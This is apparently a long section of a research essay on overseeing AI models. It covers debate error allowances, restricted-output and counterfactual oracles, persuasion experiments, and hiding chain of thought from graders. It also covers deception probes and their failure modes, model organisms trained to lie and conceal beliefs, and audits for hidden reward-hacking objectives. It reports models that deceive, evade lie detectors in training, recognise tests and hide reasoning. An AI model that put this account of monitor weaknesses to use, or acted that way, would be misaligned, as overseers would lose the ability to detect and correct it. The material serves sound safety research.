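These protocols all end with a judge's answer about a small question, and the proofs assume that the answer is right. If people are systematically wrong about some questions, a dishonest model can steer the debate towards them. Debate researchers have proposed tolerating a limited share of such errors by letting the opponent decide where they are:

1. The opponent chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable.
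2. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in an agreed collection, such as 1%.
3. When the debate reaches a marked question, the opponent may replace the human answer with any answer it likes.
4. The first model wins only if its argument survives these changes.

If both models have unlimited computing power, the first can win only with an argument that holds wherever the errors are, as long as they affect no more than that fraction of questions. The rule would be far too large to write down, so the proposal replaces it with a saved copy of the opponent. Both models can query the copy to find out whether a question is marked. The copy starts afresh for each query, so it cannot adapt its answers to the debate. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions shows whether it marks too many.

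Choosing ε is difficult because measuring how often people are wrong requires the right answers, and oversight matters most where nobody has them. One partial solution is to give a sample of the questions to teams of experts with much more time and count how often they disagree with the ordinary judges, but this misses every mistake the experts share with the judges. Another is to raise ε until the first model can no longer get useful work approved, then lower it a little. This finds the strictest setting at which useful work still gets approved, but that setting may be too lenient.

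The fraction of questions that people get wrong also depends on which questions they are asked. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but two models trained to win debates will not ask normal questions. If a dishonest model learned to end every debate on a question from that 1%, the human answer would be wrong every time. The overseer could measure the error rate on the questions that trained models ask, but nobody knows how high it would be, and it could change as training continues.

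A generous allowance can also make the protocol useless. Questions about a particular drug make up far less than 1% of the questions people could answer. If the opponent can choose its rule after hearing the topic, it could mark every question about that drug and rewrite all the evidence. The first model would then lose even when it is right, unless it could prove its case without asking people anything about the drug.

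## Limiting what the model can say to the overseer

Debate and cross-examination counter a model's argument with more argument, but an overseer can also restrict what the model may send. These restrictions make it harder for the model to tailor its case to the reader. The overseer might accept only an answer with no argument, have the model choose from a fixed list of answers, cap the length and number of messages, or have another system rewrite the argument in neutral terms. The overseer might also forbid private or repeated contact between the model and the person who approves its work, and withhold facts about that person from the model.

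### Counting the possible messages

A choice among eight options carries three bits, because 2³ = 8. Free text carries far more. Even if a writer had only two sensible choices for each word, far fewer than in real prose, a 50-word message could take 2⁵⁰ forms, about a million billion, and a 300-word message could take 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits.

An overseer can read eight messages in advance and decide how to react to each, which is impossible with a million billion. The count also limits what a model gains by choosing its message well. The most effective message on a list cannot do more than all of them added together, so

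highest chance of a bad outcome ≤ number of messages × average chance across the messages.

If a message drawn at random from a list of eight would lead to a bad decision one time in 1,000, the worst message on the list would do so at most 8 times in 1,000. This bound is useless for free text, because multiplying almost any average rate by 2⁵⁰ possible messages gives a number far above 1.

By the same formula, three bits can be enough to steer a decision. Suppose a company asks a model which of eight contractors to hire and always follows its advice, and the model benefits if one particular contractor gets the job. A random recommendation would pick that contractor with probability 1/8. The model can raise this to 8 × 1/8 = 1 by naming the contractor, without giving any argument. Restricting the model to a short list of options protects the overseer from unanticipated messages, but the model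 can still make a bad choice from the list.

Similarly, having the model answer without an argument helps only if the overseer then decides on some better basis, such as a test or the model's record on similar questions. An overseer who simply approves every answer will still approve the wrong ones.

OpenAI's Decisions API, a commercial service for software developers, already uses fixed lists of answers, though for fast sorting and not for oversight. *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) describes how the developer writes the questions and the permitted answers, and the model returns no text, only the probability that a condition holds, a choice from the list, or a score on a scale. In one example, a customer writes that a shop has charged twice for an order, and the model assigns the message to the billing department with a probability of 0.95. The developer's program can act automatically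 when the probability is above a chosen threshold and send the remaining cases to a person.

OpenAI advises developers to include an option such as "other", because otherwise the model must choose a wrong answer when the list omits the right one. The model can also communicate through the probability it reports. For example, a model that wanted to avoid human review could report high confidence. Many narrow answers can together convey a lot of information. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026), in *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化*, one request can now contain up to 400 questions. If each question had eight options, the answers could carry up to 1,200 bits.

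### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) work out what such limits could achieve against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle tries to maximise its reward, and that at least one possible answer would earn it the highest reward by manipulating people into releasing it. An oracle that can write freely will therefore give that answer.

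Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list that people have vetted in advance, which may be as short as "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the overseer could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The oracle's reward depends on what happens after it answers. If the question is which stock on the list will do best over the next week, the reward could be

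R = (number of stocks − rank of the chosen stock) / (number of stocks − 1).

With eight stocks, picking the best earns 1, the third best 5/7, and the worst 0.

People read this oracle's answers and can act on them, so an answer can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose stock A would rise 3% and stock B 1% if the oracle said nothing, and investors add 5 points to whichever stock it names. A would rise 8% if named and B would rise 6% if named, so whichever stock the oracle names comes first. Both answers earn the full reward, so the reward no longer favours A, the stock that would have risen more without the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

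The list can work for some questions with no obvious measure of success. To find out which research project to fund, the overseer could fund the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, then reward the oracle by how much better its choice turned out. The overseer may base this comparison entirely on opinion. This is useful for judgements that people can make only after seeing the results, but it also rewards the oracle for choosing a project that merely looks impressive.

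The reward must also cover only one answer at a time. An oracle that optimized for later rewards could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose the overseer considers any 5-bit message safe but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. One oracle could supply the first half and another the second, but two safe halves may combine into an unsafe answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow splitting the answer this way only if the overseer can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second.

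The guarantee holds only if every answer on the list is safe. This suits an overseer who fears an unexpected message, but it works much less well for ordinary approval. If the program under review is faulty, one of the two answers on the list, "merge", is harmful.

### The counterfactual oracle

The same paper's other design leaves the oracle free to write at length and removes its reward for influencing readers. It works as follows:

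1. A person asks for a quantity that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes its answer.
3. A random draw, with a small fixed probability, decides whether to hide the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event.
4. If the draw hides the answer, the automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer against it and pays the reward.
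5. If not, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

Write F for the true value, o for the oracle's answer and E for an erasure event. With a score of −(F − o)², the oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × [−variance of F given E − (average of F given E − o)²].

The oracle can change only the last term, which is smallest when o equals the average of F given E. Its best answer is therefore its honest estimate of what will happen if nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer could affect the world only when people read it, and the oracle gets no reward in those cases.

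Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would earn 6 when nobody read a prediction, an oracle rewarded for accuracy on answers that people read could predict 10.5 and be right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones.

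The design therefore removes any incentive from reward to make a prediction come true, or to make the reader trust, approve or release the system. In the judge-hacking experiments, a judge's acceptance was the reward. Here no answer is rewarded for its effect on a reader, so training cannot reinforce persuasion. This holds only if the oracle cannot influence the random draw or the automatic scoring. A system that had acquired other aims could still pursue them in the answers people read.

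Many questions don't suit this design. The hidden answer has to be scored against an outcome, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when nobody has seen the answer. A proposed bridge or program would have to be tested under the same condition. Questions that only human judgement can settle, such as whether a policy is fair, have no automatic score. The oracle also can't forecast what will happen once people act on its advice, because it predicts what happens if they never receive it. The overseer has to do without the hidden answers too. Asking a second oracle the same question would undermine the design, since the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

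This design suits warnings, because an overseer who asks about future failures hopes to prevent them, and so wants predictions that stop being true once somebody reads them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls these self-negating prophecies, and proposes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the model of the future that the system uses for planning. The overseer can then read every real answer, but depends on the system actually planning with that model.

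### Human length and human speed

Most oversight needs more than a three-bit answer, so it matters how much a looser limit achieves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, although it covers opinions and donations instead of approval. Across four experiments, 6,923 people recruited online held 18,978 text conversations. Each person talked to an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, or to an AI about a neutral topic as a control. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers.

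In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. In the first two experiments, the AI models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points more than the control did and 6.0 points more than the debaters did. The AI's lead shrank to 4.1 points after the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. In the third experiment, the 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, trailed the AI by 5.9 points.

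The second experiment also included an AI that had to write messages of human length at human speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a message | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | n/a |

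Restricting the AI to human pace eliminated its lead over the coached expert debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). For an overseer, the comparison with the unrestricted AI matters more. The restricted AI's messages were about a fifth as long, but its effect fell by only 4.2 points, to roughly 10 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of claims it could make. The restriction reduced the average number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations between groups, so they don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Length and delay also changed together, so the experiment can't show whether an overseer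 could limit length without adding a delay.

Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether a persuader had lied barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (0.05). A cap on the number of claims could help an overseer who checks them. At two minutes per claim, checking 12 claims takes 24 minutes and checking 37 takes 74.

The fourth experiment tested actions by having Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers ask people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The experiment did not test whether restricting the AI to shorter, slower messages would also have reduced donations.

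### From opinions and donations to expert approval

These results apply only partly to expert approval. A position on UK policy has no known right answer, so a change of opinion is not a false acceptance. An expert reviewer has criteria, records and tests, and is accountable for the decision, whereas the participants were paid to take part in a survey. Knowledge gave limited protection in this experiment, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But knowing more about a policy than most survey participants is very different from being able to check a proof.

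Other features of the experiment suggest that approval decisions are more vulnerable to persuasion. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is reassuring for elections, but an approval takes effect immediately, so a reviewer who changes their mind months later has already let the code through. The AI models also used a general persuasion strategy, and none had trained on the verdicts of the person it was trying to convince.

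### Rewriting, contact and facts about the approver

In neutral rewriting, a second system rewords the model's messages before the overseer reads them. It would turn "leading engineers agree that this design is beyond doubt safe" into "the design is safe, and the model gives no test result". This removes appeals to authority and expressions of certainty. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test rewriting, but their results suggest that changing the tone alone would achieve little. The AI models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words did not reduce the AI's persuasive advantage. If the AI persuades through the number of claims it makes, a rewrite that includes them all would retain most of its influence.

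The rewriter could drop unsourced claims, but it would then be deciding what evidence the overseer sees, and might drop a qualification that mattered. The rewriter is itself a model, so it could also be swayed by the text it is supposed to neutralise, just as some judges in the experiment on expert notes deferred to a confident conclusion.

Limiting contact makes it harder for a model to win approval through repeated attempts. Suppose a wrong answer has a 5% chance of approval each time the model submits it with a new argument. If the attempts are independent, the answer has a 64% chance of being approved at least once in 20 attempts. The overseer can prevent this by capping resubmissions or requiring new evidence for each one. Banning private contact lets a colleague read every message and raise objections. It also helps to keep the approver separate from the people who work with the model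 every day, since those people may have come to trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

A model could use facts about its reviewer to find weaknesses to exploit. For example, a model that has read a reviewer's past decisions might notice that the reviewer never examines error handling, and take shortcuts there. There is little evidence on whether withholding such facts helps. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, telling a deceptive model that its verifier was a smaller model made no clear difference. Withholding facts also does little during training, because a model trained on one judge's verdicts learns that judge's weaknesses from the rewards, even without a description of the judge.

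### Hiding the model's reasoning from graders

Current models often write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes graders as language models that read records of the model's work and give scores that feed into its reward. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing to train its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning.

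Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader keeps that reasoning useful to a separate monitor that looks for misbehaviour. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it will copy the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. A grader that reads this will lower the score. The model can avoid the penalty by solving the problem honestly or by cheating without writing the plan down, and training reinforces whichever it does. If the grader sees only the program, the reward gives the model no reason to leave the plan out of its reasoning, and a monitor can still read it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses a similar example, noting that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

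The guideline also removes one way a model could learn to persuade its grader, although that isn't its stated purpose. The model could still learn to do so through its final answer, including any argument in it.

OpenAI accidentally broke its rule against showing graders a model's reasoning while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability afterwards, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability. Redwood Research reviewed the evidence externally and mostly agreed with the analysis. The case for the rule therefore rests more on how training works than on observed harm. OpenAI's guidelines apply the rule to reinforcement learning, but not to the use of models afterwards.

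A grader that sees only the output has less evidence. It cannot see that a correct final answer came from a guess, or that a program passes its tests because the model looked up the results. If nothing in the output reveals the shortcut, the grader rewards it. The monitor may notice the shortcut, but using its findings to set rewards would recreate the pressure the rule is meant to avoid.

### What a competent overseer loses

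Every restriction in this section also applies to honest and useful explanations. The experiment by Si and colleagues on Wikipedia claims gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this can lose. By its figures, showing people GPT-3.5's explanations instead of the source passages improves average accuracy only if the explanations are right more than about 70% of the time. They were, so withholding them would have lowered overall accuracy slightly while preventing many of the errors they caused. An overseer who mainly fears approving wrong work might accept that loss.

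An expert could lose more than those crowdworkers did, because an expert can use the explanation to check the work. A ban on argument that also covers proofs, quotations and failing test inputs removes the material that makes a claim checkable. A better restriction would allow support that the overseer can test and exclude text that only urges approval. Some of the most useful support is very short. An expert may need only the number of a faulty step to find the error, but a less expert overseer may see nothing wrong with that step and would need the explanation that the limit has removed.

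## Checking the model's internal states

The safeguards described so far rely on what a model writes. An overseer with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a question and produces an answer. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of thousands of numbers, and successive layers update the list until the model can output the next token. Anything that makes the model give one answer instead of another must act through these numbers. If a model represents a claim as false while arguing for it, its activations may show this even when the argument is convincing.

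A model trained on a judge's approval can learn to write convincingly without learning to disguise its activations, because the training rewards the effect of its arguments on the judge and doesn't ordinarily reward how its activations would look to an inspector. But the overseer cannot read activations directly and has to trust some method of interpreting them.

### Training a probe

The simplest method is a probe, a classifier that takes activations and outputs a score for one property, such as deception. A developer builds one in five steps:

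1. Collect answers labelled as honest or deceptive.
2. Run the model on each answer and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups.
4. Choose a threshold, often so that only 1% of honest answers score above it.
5. Test the probe on situations unlike those in the training examples.

With h for the list of activations, the usual classifier computes

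score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that give deceptive examples high scores and honest ones low scores. For example, if there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82. Because the score depends on the mix of examples in training, it may not match the actual probability of deception, so a developer has to measure the error rates separately.

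The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were trained. One probe learned from pairs in which the same true scientific fact followed an instruction to be honest in one case and dishonest in the other. Another learned from short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) says the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

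In a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive answers caught from at least 96% to 73.2%. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that, before this correction, the probes' designers had warned that the probes were not robust enough to serve as a defence on their own.

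### What a flag is worth

How much an overseer should believe a flag also depends on how common deception is. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are deceptive, and a probe catches 80% of these with 1% false alarms. Out of 10,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

About 62% of the flags are correct (160 out of 258), and the probe misses a fifth of the deceptive answers. An answer without a flag has a 0.4% chance of being deceptive, compared with 2% for all answers. If only 0.1% of answers were deceptive, the same probe would raise about 8 correct flags and 100 false ones, so 7% of its flags would be correct.

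A flag is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as a verdict. Investigating 258 answers takes far less work than investigating 10,000. The overseer also needs to know the false-alarm rate for the kind of answer under review, because a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on ordinary conversation might give far more on fiction or legal argument.

### Truth, belief and intent

An overseer might want to know whether a claim is true, whether the model represents it as true, or whether the model intends to mislead. A probe trained on one of these can easily end up answering another, because in most training examples they go together. They can also come apart:

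| Answer | Is it true? | Does the model represent it as true? | Does the model intend to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | No | Yes | No |
| Lie | No | No | Yes |
| Accurate quotation chosen to give a false impression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Playing a flat-earther at the user's request | No | No, in its ordinary role | No |

Even a perfect honesty check misses sincere mistakes, which only a check of the claim itself can catch. If a model gives 1,000 wrong answers and 200 of them are lies, a perfect lie detector catches the 200 and misses the other 800. An overseer who approved every answer the detector didn't flag would have a false acceptance rate of 80%.

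Intent is the hardest of the three to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something, and contrasts it with a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may simply have learned that whining opens the door. The paper discusses a model that summarised loan applications under a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically, which the monitor missed. The model might have planned this, or training might have given it a habit of harsher wording. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the listener believes. Without such tests, the developer doesn't know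 which label to give the example in step 1.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes confuse truth with other things. They had three language models answer questions both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as an astronomer who insists that the Sun circles the Earth. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent answer as an ordinary assistant. At first, each answer appeared after the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's instructions alone. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answer after the character's instructions, so the instructions no longer distinguished the two.

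A further test checked whether a probe detects truth or obedience to instructions. The model was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The figures below, for Llama 3.3 70B, are the chance that a probe ranks a true answer as more truthful than a false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher.

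| Probe | Each answer after its own instructions | Both after the character's instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Cooney and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

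Cundy and Gleave's probe still did well in the second column, probably because its training pairs had the same instructions and differed only in the answer. But it almost always ranked "[11]" above "(13)", so it seems to have learned to detect obedience more than truth. The new probe did well partly because its training data included true answers that broke instructions. Its result with the characters is therefore better evidence than its perfect score in the last column, which was to be expected.

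A low score in the second column is a failure only if the overseer wants to know whether an answer contradicts the model's ordinary beliefs. A probe for intent to mislead arguably should not flag a model for playing a requested part. The researchers also warn that other confusions probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.17 with the characters.

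### Models trained to lie

In most of these experiments, the model lies because someone tells it to. Overseers worry more about a model that has acquired a reason to lie during training. To study that case, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms (models given a fault on purpose). One acts on a hidden belief that the user is female. It uses feminine word forms when translating the user's English into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender. In its private reasoning, it writes that it knows the user's gender and should deny knowing it.

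The researchers compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Among 31 models told to lie, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detectors generally did better on the more capable ones. On the models trained to lie, two earlier methods, one of them the Goldowsky-Dill approach, fell to 0.52 and 0.50. The researchers' own probe scored 0.65. It reads the model's activations at its answer to the question "Did you lie?", so it doesn't depend on the answer being true. At that balanced accuracy, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers would catch only 31% of lies.

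A language model that read the tested model's written reasoning did best, at 0.82. However, Cooney and colleagues had confirmed each hidden belief by finding it in that reasoning, which favours a detector that reads it. Some bias of this kind is hard to avoid, because to label an answer as a lie, researchers must establish what the model believes, which already requires a way to detect the lie. Their tests therefore leave out any model that conceals a belief everywhere they look. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools, but cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

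### Using a detector in training

A developer with a detector that can spot deception may want to train against the detector by rewarding the model less for answers it flags. The model can then earn a high reward either by being honest or by deceiving in ways the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave studied this with small Llama models and simulated reviewers who preferred deceptive answers unless the detector flagged them.

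Some of the trained models became honest, while others deceived in most of their answers and evaded the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector missed few lies, when the training method let the model explore fewer new kinds of answer, and when a penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point. None of these conditions removed the incentive to deceive, because an undetected deception still earned more reward than the truth. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training. Their results come from one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and don't show whether the same conditions would keep a much larger model honest.

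Even without such training, a deceptive model has repeated chances to get past the probe if the overseer discards each flagged answer and asks for another. Unlimited resubmissions to a human reviewer create the same problem.

### Describing activations in words

A probe can detect only what its developer trained it to detect. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for needs a more open-ended tool, and researchers have recently built several that turn activations into words.

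Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would change the final activations, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over 1,000 texts gives a matrix J. For activations h, the lens computes

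word scores = W × norm(J × h),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final activations into scores for possible next tokens. The average matters because it picks out concepts the model could talk about in many contexts, and not only those it is about to mention.

In a model with a tendency to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", although the model hadn't written that it suspected a test. Removing these representations sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour, which suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. This information is valuable to an overseer who approves a model based on its test results.

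The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of what the model represents lies outside the part the lens reads. The absence of a word like "trick" is therefore weak evidence that the model is honest. The model also partly controls which words appear, since instructing it to think about a topic makes related words show up. This control is imperfect, as the lens showed "damn" when a model failed to suppress a thought as instructed.

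An activation oracle answers questions about activations in full sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how researchers insert another model's activations into the oracle's prompt at reserved positions, followed by an ordinary question. A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The describer's reward is

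−‖h − ĥ‖²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction, so a description earns more if it preserves more of the information in h. In their trained systems, the descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A second method, which traces how internal features affect an output, also showed that the model had calculated 491 in advance.

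### Auditing for a hidden objective

An audit looks for a fault in the model as a whole instead of in a single answer. Marks and colleagues (2025) created a well-known test case, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe and reuse. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that score AI answers, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditor has to discover both the odd behaviours and their common cause, which is that the model is exploiting what it knows about reward models.

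In earlier work, automated auditors succeeded only if they had some access to the model's training data, which includes documents that reveal the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, different sets of tools. The agent could find the common cause without any training data when it had activation descriptions and could converse normally with the model. Typically, it asked for a recipe, noticed that the recipe included chocolate, and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

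Some choices made this easier than a real audit. The researchers read activations at a layer where previous work had already located the relevant information. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from activations, which the previous rules had undervalued. Activation descriptions helped the agent find the cause of the odd behaviours, but didn't help it find significantly more of them.

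*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, is less favourable to internal evidence. It includes 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

| Tools, in addition to conversation | Success rate |
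|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't examine the model's internals. Tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents about their behaviour and then given the weaker training against confession. They gave no such benefit on harder models. Some tools produced useful evidence, but the agent rarely used them, couldn't distinguish the evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from it. Sheshadri and colleagues used a weaker agent than the one in the reward-model audit, so a better investigator might gain more from the same tools.

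Both audits used models that had something to find, so their success rates don't show how often an auditor would report a hidden objective in a model that has none. An overseer needs this false positive rate to interpret an auditor's report, just as they need it to interpret a probe's output.

### When an AI interprets the evidence

A description of activations is itself AI-written text that can persuade the overseer. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied often contained false claims about the text the model had been reading, such as naming a document that the text never mentioned. An overseer can catch such errors by checking the text, but there is no such text for checking a claim about what the model was planning.

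The interpreter may also share the faults of the model it interprets, because in these systems it usually starts as a copy of that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that their describer may still report honestly when the original would not, since its reward depends on how completely it describes the activations. This seems a reasonable hope, but a description can leave out 20% to 40% of the variation and still earn a good reward. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether activations contain a concept and whether the oracle can put it into words. An oracle that can't express a concept would give the overseer false reassurance when that concept is present.

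Asking a question about a model's internal states can make the answer less reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their oracles made up confident explanations and that rewording a question shifted scores by about 10%. Asking whether a model was being deceptive suggests an answer, so a mention of deception is stronger evidence when it appears in a description written without a question.

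The overseer can test an interpretation of the model's internal states. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but a user asked it for an odd one. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Descriptions of its activations, however, stated that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind. This suggests that the original description was relevant to the model's choice.

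Such tests don't always work. A similar edit to a planned rhyme succeeded only about half the time. With less effort, a reader can give more weight to broad themes than to details, and to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because these were more often true in the researchers' tests.

An overseer who can list the possible answers in advance can also avoid free text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares ways to measure how sure an oracle is, using models trained to hold a secret word. Having the oracle score each word on a list was more accurate than the alternatives for all four oracles, and gave the confidence figures that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Scoring a list leaves no room for a persuasive story, but it works only when the true answer is on the list.

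### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations, but it is weaker evidence in principle because it, too, is text the model writes. The model can leave out a consideration that affected its answer, as with the reward for even numbers, but that consideration must be present in the activations to have any effect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same gap in 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. They generated descriptions of the model's activations at 50 random tokens per transcript and looked for signs that it suspected a test. In seven evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had such signs in the descriptions but no mention of suspicion in the written output. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. But in a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the written reasoning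 revealed suspicion more often than the activation descriptions did, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Activations contain more information than the text, but an overseer sees only the part that the tool extracts.

An admission in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence of misbehaviour, but how much the absence of one tells us depends on how often the reasoning reveals misbehaviour when it occurs. If a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and its reasoning reveals this 90% of the time, finding no admission lowers the chance of misbehaviour to 0.2%. If the reasoning reveals it only half the time, the chance falls only to 1%.

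OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to the passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI measures monitorability by how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour appears in its reasoning.

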